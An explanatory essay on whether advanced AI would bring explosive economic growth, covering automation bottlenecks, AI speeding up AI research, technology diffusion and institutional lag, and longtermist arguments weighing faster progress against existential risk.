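Both paths change if machines can never do some tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow simulation, it would take about 75 years before anyone could tell from economic growth which future they were in.

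Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. He was responding to their January version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. The March version cut these gains to 3% and 13% and added the computer-industry simulation, which partly addresses his objection.

Coey's best point is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have enormous incentives to work on whatever was holding up production. But these weak links have always been expensive, and the historical rate of automation already reflects attempts to get rid of them. Hospitals and builders, for example, have had good reasons to automate for decades. For automation to speed up, AI would have to make such attempts much more successful, as well as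 more profitable.

He also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, as Erdil and Besiroglu do. If these workers could do every task, no human weak links would remain and σ would hardly matter. So the disagreement is mostly about when they will be able to do every task. Jones and Tonetti think people will spend at least several more decades rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classes and looking after confused patients at night. Someone who expects robots to do all of this by the early 2030s should expect explosive growth much sooner than 2060, even if σ is 0.3.

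In a later simulation in Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% by 2040, which would still be too slow for such a person. I don't think progress in software justifies assuming general-purpose robots by then, because robots have to be manufactured and have to work safely in millions of different buildings.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years. Writing code is only part of research, so automating it could speed up research a lot or only modestly.

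The most direct evidence about the overall pace is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

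AI could produce a speed-up of that size without doing most of the research. In the weak-links formula with σ at 0.5, 41% of research work would have to become free, or 23% if researchers put all the time they save into the other tasks. An explosion would require AI to take over the remaining research work as well.

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast for the AI Futures Project, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their dates have moved a lot. In January, The Independent reported that the same group had just postponed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the latest change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher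 in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Tests of research ability give conflicting answers, depending on how much of the research process they cover. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems and measured how much computing each needed for its experiments to reach a given score. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can find one worth solving.

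According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but AI research is often more open-ended. In two case studies, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected the results. Two cases are a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

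Judgement about research is also hard to test. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, where the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, which suggests that good judgement about research would also be hard to train.

Suppose choosing problems and judging results make up 10% of research work and only people can do them. With the same people doing those tasks, unlimited AI labour on everything else would speed up research tenfold at σ = 0.5 and 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. Even a 2.7-fold speedup would be a big change for the AI industry, but progress would keep accelerating only if AI learned to do the last 10%. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current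 AI automates each one. Repeating those ratings would show whether AI is automating more of the hardest tasks too, which an average over all tasks could hide.

### Where does explosive growth lead?

Limits on energy and matter would eventually slow growth even if AI removed every human bottleneck. Explosive growth would therefore be the steep part of an S-curve, but a society growing that fast would still reach technological maturity much sooner than one growing at 2% a year.

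Faster growth would make being ahead matter more until growth levelled off. At 2% growth, a society ten years ahead of another is 1.2 times as rich, while at 30% it is 14 times as rich. That gap could decide who controls resources or wins a war. But if both societies survive and remain free to develop, the one behind still reaches the same level of technology ten years later.

The dangers may also come before most of the gains. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't take off until nearly all the weak links are removed, but breaking a single link can do enormous damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system while people still did most of the economy's work.

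## Do institutions and culture speed up with technology?

A weak link in the economy can be an institution as well as a task. A new drug helps nobody until a regulator approves it and doctors learn when to prescribe it. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn called this delay *cultural lag*. Machines and methods change first, and the laws, habits and organisations around them adjust later. In one of his examples, machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but states did not begin to pass workers' compensation laws until around 1910.

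People who doubt the value of a rapid transition often say that institutions and culture don't grow exponentially. They may mean that institutions change slowly, in which case fast technology may get ahead of the rules for using it. They may mean that there is a limit to how good institutions can get, in which case compounding growth can't keep improving government forever. Or they may mean that institutions restrict how fast anyone benefits from new technology, in which case faster invention is worth less than it seems, even if institutions can keep improving without limit.

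### How long do new technologies take to spread?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach countries around the world. Records of first use are patchy, so the paper infers the date from the shape of later growth. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 in the United States (25 years after the first American steamboat patent), 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

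Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated the average lag between invention and adoption at 45 years, revised from 47 before publication. But lags have been shrinking for two centuries, by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extend this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. Their average lag is 41 years, with enormous variation:

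| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of the decline comes from when the data end. The 4G records stop in 2023, 14 years after the first commercial network, so they can't include a longer lag, whereas lags for steamships could be more than two centuries long. The lags also reflect factors other than institutions. Solar power spread slowly mainly because solar cells were expensive for decades, and government reform would not have made them cheap in 1960.

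A technology can also arrive in a country long before most people there use it. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies that have adopted a technology use it, on average, only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. The figure for 4G is 135%, but it is based on the number of people within reach of a signal, including those who don't own a phone.

### Why did factories take so long to electrify?

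According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to supply half. By 1929, forty-five years after their first use in a factory by Devine's (1983) dating, they supplied about 78%. Productivity gains also came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

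In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one department without stopping the others. But these changes often required a new factory, which didn't pay while the old one still worked.

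David and Wright also point to changes outside the factory, since better motors alone would not have produced the boom of the 1920s. Electricity companies largely escaped control by town and city governments, which made it easier to raise money for regional power networks. The end of mass immigration from Europe pushed up wages, and employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers.

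*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) examines the delay using records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over that period. Damron compares the same mills before and after they switched, and finds that electrification raised their output and productivity. Factories that had already invested in water power were slower to switch than those using steam. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made factories more likely to switch, but only within about 30 kilometres.

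Sunk investments, finance and missing power lines therefore caused much of the delay in electrifying factories, and managers' habits caused only part of it. For factories to electrify two decades sooner, as in Philippon's thought experiment, power lines, loans and new buildings would have had to come earlier, as well as motors. This supports the claim that a technology's benefits depend on more than its invention, but it doesn't show that the other changes had to take forty years. A government that wanted electrification badly enough could have paid for the power lines.

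### Is culture changing faster?

Ogburn's theory suggests that culture lags behind technology, but many people feel that culture itself is speeding up. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and longhouses with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. Over one year, the typical dimension of an object changes by about 2.2% and that of an animal by about 1.5%. Over a thousand years the figures are 42% and 6%, so human technology evolves faster than animals' bodies.

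But an annual change of 2.2%, always in the same direction, would multiply an object's dimension by about 2.8 billion in a thousand years. A typical object changes by less than half in that time, because most short-run changes stall or reverse. Measuring change over a few years therefore greatly exaggerates how much a culture changes over the long term. Archaeologists can also date recent objects more precisely, which lets them measure change over shorter intervals. Perreault concludes that this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in recent periods.

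Modern culture may also change more slowly than it seems to, for similar reasons. In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and co-authors compared 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles with populations of finches, moths and snails. They tracked traits such as loud guitars in songs and engine power in cars. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that the culture changed at about the same pace as the animals. The team chose animals that biologists had studied because they hoped to watch them evolve, which could explain the apparent conflict with Perreault's result.

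Other evidence points to acceleration. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, find that the number of albums reaching first place rose over three decades from about a dozen a year to about 40. Albums used to take more than a month to reach first place, but now they usually enter the chart there or never reach it. Both findings about music can be true, because listeners can replace their favourite albums more often without changing the kind of music they like.

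These studies measure songs and arrowheads, so they are only indirect evidence about institutions. They also don't rule out compounding growth in culture. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes archaeological evidence that cultural traits can accumulate exponentially, with long periods of little change broken by short bursts. A society's institutions might therefore barely progress for decades and then progress quickly.

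### Does the quality of institutions have a ceiling?

*The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) examines how well governments carry out the policies they have already adopted. It describes an experiment in which researchers posted ten wrongly addressed letters to each of 159 countries. Nearly every country has signed an agreement to return such letters within 30 days, but their ability to do so varied widely. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days, while 25 countries returned none.

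Andrews and colleagues rescale each of three existing indices of state capability so that the lowest score on record, usually Somalia's, is 0 and the highest, usually Singapore's, is 10. They then calculate how long 102 developing countries would take to reach strong capability if recent trends continued.

| Capability in 2012 | Countries | Declining | Would reach strong capability this century |
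|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or very weak | 49 | 36 | 3 |
| Middle | 45 | 31 | 8 |
| Strong | 8 | – | Already there |

These results are alarming, but they can't show whether institutions have a ceiling. On a scale that stops at 10, a country that starts at 5 and improves by 2% a year reaches the top after 35 years. The top score represents the best government observed so far, not the best one possible. Indices of democracy also have a maximum, so they can't show exponential growth even if institutions are improving exponentially.

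Institutions could reach a ceiling in fairness or reliability and still become much faster and cheaper. A post office can't return more than ten letters out of ten, but it could keep handling more letters per worker. A court can't decide more than 100% of its cases fairly, but it might decide them at a thousandth of the cost.

One of the three indices also adjusts its scores every year, so it shows only a country's position relative to others. A government that improves more slowly than the others would appear to decline. Another index is comparable over time, but its growth rates have a correlation of only 0.55 with those from the first. The evidence that most weak states have made little progress is therefore better than the evidence that any particular one has become worse.

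Computers and the internet spread through most of the world during these years but did not produce a general rise in state capability. New technology doesn't automatically improve the institutions that use it. Still, Bangladesh, India and Vietnam all grew quickly in the same decades, so an economy can benefit from technology without first having a government as capable as Singapore's.

The stagnation of weak states also complicates the plateau argument. If a country's institutions are getting worse, waiting won't bring them level with other countries'. Once all countries reached the same technological ceiling, that country would have access to the same machines as the rest, but its government might not be able to use them well.

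### A century of technology in ten years

If advanced AI greatly accelerates research, institutions may face much faster changes than those Ogburn studied. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that all the developments from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

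If people had also thought, talked and learned ten times faster, none of this would have changed the course of events, because twenty minutes would have felt like more than three hours. But technology can speed up without people thinking any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances as it actually did but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have much less time to understand each development before they had to respond to the next.

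Some research would also accelerate less than the rest. AI could advance mathematics or computer science without waiting for physical experiments, while drug development would still depend on slow tests. Decisions about new technology would be even slower, because elections and legislative sessions follow fixed timetables and people often learn what a rule does only after living with it. If technology advanced at ten times today's pace, a law that takes five years to pass would arrive after fifty years' worth of change at today's rate.

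Institutions might respond to new technology sooner than they do now and still not keep up. If they adapted three times as fast while technology advanced ten times as fast, each response would come after more than three times as much technological change as it does now. How much institutions speed up relative to technology therefore matters more than whether they speed up at all.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help people make better decisions, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace of decision-making. They don't argue that an accelerated century would be worse than an ordinary one, but they want governments to prepare before the acceleration begins, for instance by removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI.

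### Can people hurry institutions?

Some institutions have changed very quickly. Printing was about 65 years old when Martin Luther published his theses in 1517, and by 1555 the Holy Roman Empire had legally recognised Lutheran churches. Printers spread Luther's arguments much faster than scribes could have, though the churches also needed princes willing to protect them.

Mass schooling spread even faster in Japan. The government founded a national school system in 1872, and nearly all children were attending elementary school by about 1910. Comin and Hobijn find that Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but twentieth-century inventions about as early as the United States. Most of this catch-up came after the political changes that began in the late 1860s. Better institutions can therefore speed up the adoption of technology, as well as the other way round.

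The internet also changed institutions quickly, but not always for the better, and an institution can collapse much faster than a new one can be built. American newspapers lost roughly 70% of their advertising revenue between 2005 and 2018 as advertisers moved online. Many towns lost their local paper, and nobody has replaced the reporters who used to attend council meetings.

AI has spread faster than any of these technologies. More than a billion people were using it within four years of ChatGPT's release, which rules out a forty-year adoption lag for chatbots. But widespread use doesn't mean that jobs have been reorganised. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and keeps every approval step is like a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. It may save some time, but the larger gains depend on changing how the work is done.

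Officials could use AI to read public comments, draft regulations, process applications and compare possible agreements before a negotiation. If such work takes half the time needed to make a decision, and consultations, votes and appeals take the other half, then AI that did its half instantly would make decisions twice as fast. That would be a large improvement for most governments, but far less than a tenfold speedup.

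To go further, people would have to shorten consultations and appeals or let AI take part on their behalf. AI negotiators could explore thousands of possible treaties overnight and leave politicians to choose among a few. But some delays exist so that the people affected by a decision can understand it and object. If those delays were removed, some of the speed gained would come from the institution doing less of its job.

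### Which institutions should change?

Not everyone who takes institutional limits seriously wants slower technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by human and organisational change. Two of them had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a normal technology in the way electricity and the internet are, which allows for enormous effects.

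Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They find this assumption among AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing improvements in AI. They disagree equally with people who treat existing professions and regulations as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. For example, Kapoor and colleagues criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

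Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether people could redesign the trials, a question sceptics often leave out. Covid-19 vaccine developers went from the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorised vaccines in less than a year, partly by overlapping stages of testing and preparing to manufacture before the results were in. But the virus was so widespread that researchers quickly learned whether vaccinated people were catching it less often, whereas a trial of a drug that slows dementia has to last long enough for untreated patients to get worse.

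Neely (2026) mostly agrees in his reply, *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, and applies the argument to companies, where he thinks approval chains and procurement rules now matter more than what AI can do. He raises the objection that organisations in a hurry may remove controls they later wish they had kept, but answers that doing nothing isn't neutral, because the tools arrive anyway. That is a good reason to review the controls, but not to assume that most of them are useless, since an approval step that looks like habit may be the only check for fraud.

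The value of faster technology depends on whether institutions delay its benefits by a fixed time or limit how many inventions people can absorb each year. Suppose AI produces a century's worth of inventions in ten years, and each takes another 15 years to reach the public. People have all of them after 25 years instead of 115. If the delay is 47 years, they have them after 57 years instead of 147. The benefits arrive 90 years sooner in both cases, so a fixed delay doesn't reduce the time saved.

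A limit on how fast institutions can put inventions to use has a much larger effect. If there are only enough trial sites, inspectors and trained staff to handle one year's worth of inventions each year, the century's benefits take a hundred years to arrive, however fast the inventions come. Faster research would still help people choose the best inventions first, but most would have to wait. Doubling the institutions' capacity would save fifty years. A government that wanted the benefits sooner would then do better to hire inspectors than to fund more research.

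Adoption lags look mostly like delays that are getting shorter. Weak state capability looks more like a limit on how much new technology a country can absorb, because a health ministry that can't deliver today's medicines won't deliver ten times as many just because scientists have invented them. The claim that institutions hold back benefits is therefore strongest for medicine, public services and construction, where new technology needs approval, staff or buildings. It is much weaker for software that people can download.

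But technologies that spread without much help from institutions are also the most likely to spread before governments can regulate them. If a billion people can start using a new kind of AI within months, a government that takes five years to regulate it will spend those years reacting to problems. Society could then lack technologies it wants while having too little control over those it already has. Patients might wait a decade for drugs that AI designed in a week, while someone could make a dangerous virus without waiting for a regulator's approval.

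This weakens the case for choosing a single speed for the whole transition. A government could expand its capacity to test medicines while slowing the release of AI models that are easy to misuse. Separating the two would be difficult, though, because the same model may help design both medicines and viruses.

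## If a plateau is coming, what is lost by arriving later?

Suppose institutions keep pace with technology, and a slower transition brings society to the same plateau in equally good condition, only later. The people who live through the slower growth lose income, but it is less clear what their distant descendants lose. Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that they lose very little.

Christiano was answering an argument he kept hearing from academics, engineers and philanthropists, that because progress has made life much better in the past, more progress should make the future much better too. He agrees about the past, but thinks those gains had a clear cause that won't last forever. Better technology improves life at the time and also helps people develop the next technology. While that second effect lasts, a gain made today still benefits people a century later. But growth has physical limits,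 and the effect stops once there is little left to develop. People born after that live in what he calls a saturated world, where how fast their ancestors progressed no longer affects how well they live.

In his example, the world of 1900 magically replaces the world of 1800. Someone living in 1850 would then have had the technology of 1950, and someone living today would have the technology of a century from now. But a person born a million years from now would notice no difference, because both histories would have levelled off long before then. Two centuries of rising living standards are therefore good evidence about the next few generations, but almost no evidence about people in the very distant future.

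Christiano believes most people underestimate the benefits of progress, and that these benefits should dominate the choices of anyone who cares only about the next hundred years, or perhaps the next five hundred. For the longer run, he thinks the kind of progress matters about ten times as much as the amount. For instance, he expected faster progress in AI to greatly benefit his own generation, but thought understanding where AI was heading was probably more important.

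### What did his critics say?

One commenter replied that some dangers, such as asteroid strikes, happen at times that don't depend on how advanced society is. If such events had a 0.01% chance of happening each year, there would be nearly a 10% chance of one in the next thousand years, and a more advanced society would be more likely to survive it. Christiano answered that the thousand years are irrelevant, because reaching safety one year sooner avoids one year of risk, so at that rate arriving a year sooner is worth 0.01% of the future.

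He also thought the true risk was lower than 0.01%, and humanity's history supports this. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and at 0.01% a year the chance of surviving that long would be about one in ten trillion. A typical species lasts roughly a million years. If natural disasters have about a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity each year, arriving a year earlier saves about a millionth of the future by avoiding that risk. The commenter was more worried about hostile aliens, but they would have to arrive in the brief period before humanity matured, out of the hundreds of millions of years when they could have come.

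The same commenter objected that people know how to speed up progress but have little evidence that they can steer it. Christiano replied that protecting people directly against natural disasters would do more. He estimated that cutting next year's risk of disaster by 1% does about as much good as 1% more progress that year. Because the world spends far less on such protection than on progress, he expected extra money to do more good there. He also favoured research on better institutions and decision-making.

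There are some estimates of what such protection would achieve. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, cites a 2007 calculation that spending $20 billion on asteroid defence would save an average of 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 per year. But asteroids are a small and unusually measurable risk. For engineered diseases, the paper cites estimates from $0.10 to $100 per year of life. That is a thousandfold range, so the commenter was right that nobody knows very precisely what efforts to steer progress achieve.

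Another commenter pointed out that skipping a year at today's level gives the world an extra year at the plateau, which could be a very good trade. Christiano agreed that this could matter in principle but expected the gain to be a tiny fraction of the future's total value.

### How much is a one-year head start worth?

Ord derives the size of this gain. Let v(t) be the value of everything that happens in year t, with v₀ the value today and v_end the value in humanity's last year. Suppose humanity ends at time T, for a reason that progress can't affect.

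Without a head start, people live through the curve from 0 to T. With a head start of δt, they skip the first δt of the curve. The end date hasn't moved, so they also live through an extra δt beyond the point where the curve would have stopped. Both futures contain everything in between. The skipped slice is worth about v₀δt and the added slice about v_end δt, which gives

gain ≈ (v_end − v₀) · δt

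T doesn't appear in the formula, so if today is worth 1 unit a year and the plateau 20, a one-year head start is worth 19 units, or 95% of a year on the plateau, whether the plateau lasts a thousand years or a million. A one-year delay loses about the same amount. The formula is approximate because value changes a little within each slice, but if value changes by less than 5% a year, each slice is accurate to within 5% for head starts of up to a year.

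This result depends heavily on the plateau. If value grew by 2% a year until the end, a one-year head start would make every later year 2% better, and so add 2% to the value of the whole future. With a million-year plateau, the same head start adds about one part in a million. In an essay for Forethought, Ord notes that progress usually continues forever in economic models. Moving the curve forward then always brings more of it into the period being considered, and the question of what happens at the end doesn't arise.

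Greaves and MacAskill reach the same conclusion by dividing history into periods. Advancing progress by one period is worth the value of the last period minus the value of the first. Greaves and MacAskill expect well-being to level off within a few thousand years if the population and people's capacity for well-being stay roughly as they are now, and in that case the gain is modest. But they also imagine a civilisation of 10^17 people whose lives are ten times as good as ours. One extra year of that civilisation would be worth more than 100,000 times as much as the whole lives of everyone alive today.

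A head start therefore still has value if a plateau is coming, but that value is small compared with the rest of the future, so anything affecting the whole future matters much more. In Ord's comparison, a one-year head start in a million-year future is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving the dangers of the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since gaining a whole year might take the work of everyone alive for a year. Realistic head starts would last days, and ten days would be worth about as much as a one-in-37-million improvement in survival.

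The formula uses the value of humanity's final year, which may not be its best. If civilisation slowly declines as the stars burn out, until life is worse than it is now, a permanent head start replaces a year like this one with a worse one. In that case, a head start does the most good if it lasts until civilisation's peak and then wears off.

### Would a permanent speed-up be worth more?

A speed-up seems more valuable, because the time it saves keeps growing. Suppose a society moves along the same curve γ times as fast, so that γ is 1.01 for a 1% speed-up. It gets through its original future in T/γ years, which leaves T(1 − 1/γ) years to spare before the end date. Those years are worth about v_end each. Without the speed-up, they would have been worth v̄, the average value of a year over the whole future. Ord's formula is therefore

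gain ≈ (v_end − v̄) · (1 − 1/γ) · T

This formula does include T. If value rose in a straight line for a million years, the average year would be worth half as much as the final year, and a 1% speed-up would be worth nearly 5,000 years at the final level.

A long plateau removes most of this gain, because nearly every year is worth about as much as the final year. In the earlier example, a society grows by 2% a year until its income is 20 times today's, and value is proportional to income. Over a million years, the average year is worth 19.998 units. A 1% speed-up is worth only about 20 units, the value of one year on the plateau. If the future were twice as long, the gap between v_end and v̄ would halve and the gain from the speed-up would stay the same.

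Speed-ups would keep their value if growth continued for most of history. Ord suggests that a civilisation spreading through space might grow roughly with the cube of time. The average year would then be worth a quarter as much as the final year, and a 1% speed-up would add about 3% to the value of the whole future. But this would require the civilisation to expand faster for as long as it kept spreading. It is hard to see how people today could bring that about, since their distant descendants will already have strong reasons to build the fastest ships they can.

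### Thirty-four years against a million

The 3% path in the earlier example is the 2% path run 1.49 times as fast. With that number, the speed-up formula gives a gain of 682 units, or 34 plateau-years, the same result as adding up the incomes year by year. The slower society arrives fifty years later but loses only 34 plateau-years, because its income is rising during the extra years of growth.

The loss is fixed, so its share of the future depends almost entirely on how long the plateau lasts. The last column of the table shows what chance of reaching the plateau the slower society would need to do equally well on average, assuming the faster society has an 80% chance.

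| Length of plateau | Share lost on the slower path | Chance of arrival that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 6.8% | 86% |
| 5,000 years | 0.68% | 80.5% |
| 1 million years | 0.0034% | 80.003% |
| 1 billion years | 0.0000034% | 80.000003% |

With a million-year plateau, slower growth is worthwhile if it raises the chance of reaching the plateau by even one part in 29,000. With a 500-year plateau, slower growth would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk of never getting there. That is a lot to expect from slower growth alone, so a reasonable person could prefer the faster path.

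The height of the plateau matters much less. If the plateau were at a million times today's income instead of twenty times, the slower society would arrive about 230 years late and lose 214 plateau-years, only 0.02% of a million-year plateau. Someone who suspects that the limits to growth are higher than physicists estimate can therefore accept most of the argument, as long as growth ends early in humanity's history.

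Cowen accepts that existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long periods. He intends his case for growth to apply to shorter ones, and has suggested that advanced civilisation will probably last another six or seven hundred years. He is therefore close to the first row of the table, while Christiano is close to the last two. They disagree much more about how long civilisation will last than about how to value it.

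However, expecting civilisation to last only a few more centuries mostly means expecting a catastrophe. If civilisation on the plateau had a 0.2% chance of ending each year, it would last 500 years on average. Permanently lowering that chance to 0.187% would add another 34 years, the same gain as the faster path. So even with such a short future, the case for speed depends on people being unable to reduce the annual risk by about a fifteenth.

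Ruling out a long future also takes great confidence. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's argument, even a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years, implies at least 100 trillion future lives on average. The same chance adds a million years to humanity's expected future. Someone 99.9% sure of Cowen's few centuries would still belong in the table's third row.

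Many people distrust arguments that multiply a small chance by an enormous benefit, with good reason when the chance is little more than a guess. But 0.1% is not tiny by the standards of everyday risks. A government that thought a dam had a 0.1% chance of failing each year would want to repair it.

### Astronomical waste

In 2003 Nick Bostrom calculated how many potential lives are lost through delay if humanity could eventually settle other stars, a loss he called *astronomical waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people. About that many potential lives would then be lost with every century of delay, or more than ten trillion per second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

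Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though these numbers seem to make speed most urgent. A delay might lose a few centuries' worth of future lives, but an existential catastrophe would lose all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hardly change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. Since 1% of a billion years is ten million years, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would outweigh a delay of more than ten million years.

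The losses from delay and from catastrophe are both measured in potential lives, so the comparison is the same whether a star supports ten billion people or a million times as many. A higher figure increases both losses in the same proportion. The comparison depends on how long the resources last and how quickly delay uses them up.

Waiting also puts some resources permanently out of reach. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are moving away so fast that a ship leaving too late could never catch them, even at nearly the speed of light. Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still reachable in principle and that three of them pass out of reach every year. He gives these losses for longer delays:

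| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

A fifty-year delay would lose about 150 galaxies, each with billions of stars, but this is only about a hundred-millionth of what humanity could reach. An equally small improvement in the chance of setting out at all would make up for the loss, as would slightly faster ships or slightly better societies in the galaxies that people do settle.

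Bostrom's conclusion applies to people who count every future life equally, including lives that may never begin. He thought someone concerned mainly with existing people should care much more about speed, since those people may not live to see a late arrival.

### Which assumptions matter most?

In all of these results, a good year in the distant future counts as much as a good year now. The plateau argument fails if value is discounted by 1% for each year of delay, because the slower path in the example would then be worth about 25% less than the faster one, even if the plateau lasted forever.

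Few moral philosophers accept such a rate. Ord adds that in experiments, people choosing between benefits for others, such as future generations, are roughly indifferent to the timing. Economists have better reasons to discount money, but those reasons don't apply to well-being itself.

The chance that humanity will go extinct is also a good reason to give later years less weight. A constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year has the same effect as a 0.1% discount rate, and the slower path then loses about 3% of the expected value of the future. For the expected future to be a million years long, the yearly risk has to fall to about one in a million. It might fall that far once people live around many stars, because no single disaster could easily reach them all, but nobody has shown that it will. The yearly risk from weapons and other technologies may well be higher than one in a million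 now, so the argument depends on a future society being far safer than today's.

The loss from delay is also smaller if well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If a person on the plateau has twice the well-being of a person today on that scale, the slower path loses about 12 plateau-years instead of 34.

Adding up value across time also favours safety over speed, but not every moral theory adds up value this way. One alternative ranks futures by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. The figures here assume a constant population and exclude people who have already died. In the original example, a catastrophe that cut a million-year plateau to a thousand years would lower the average by only about 6%, because people in the shorter history would be nearly as well off. With a thousand-year plateau, taking the slower path lowers the average by about 3%. Speed and survival would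 then matter to a similar degree. But on this view, losing 999,000 good years is a minor setback, which most people would find very hard to accept.

The least realistic assumption is that a delay changes only the date. Slower growth might give people time to make a dangerous technology safe, or it might make a war more likely. Fifty years of slower growth would alter governments, alliances and research in so many ways that the chance of reaching the plateau would almost certainly change by at least one part in 29,000.

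## What does delay cost people alive today?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a later society could have prevented most of those deaths, the people who die before the plateau begins get nothing from it, however long it lasts. On the impersonal view this is a small loss, because other people will live on the plateau instead. On the person-affecting view, the benefits to those other people don't make up for what the dead have lost.

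Speed can therefore matter a great deal on the person-affecting view even without endless compounding, because one large improvement within people's lifetimes is enough. Ordinary growth would be too slow, since even the 3% path takes about a century to reach its ceiling, and almost everyone now alive will be dead by then. But superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) might arrive within decades and might find treatments for ageing.

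Bostrom (2003) counted all possible future people when he argued for putting safety before speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when superintelligence should arrive if only people now alive count.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will die anyway. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it now has a chance x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

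(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

The result depends on a huge jump in lifespan. The break-even risk would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, and to 2.4% if it added one year. Faster growth that did not affect ageing could still make people richer, but it would justify far less risk.

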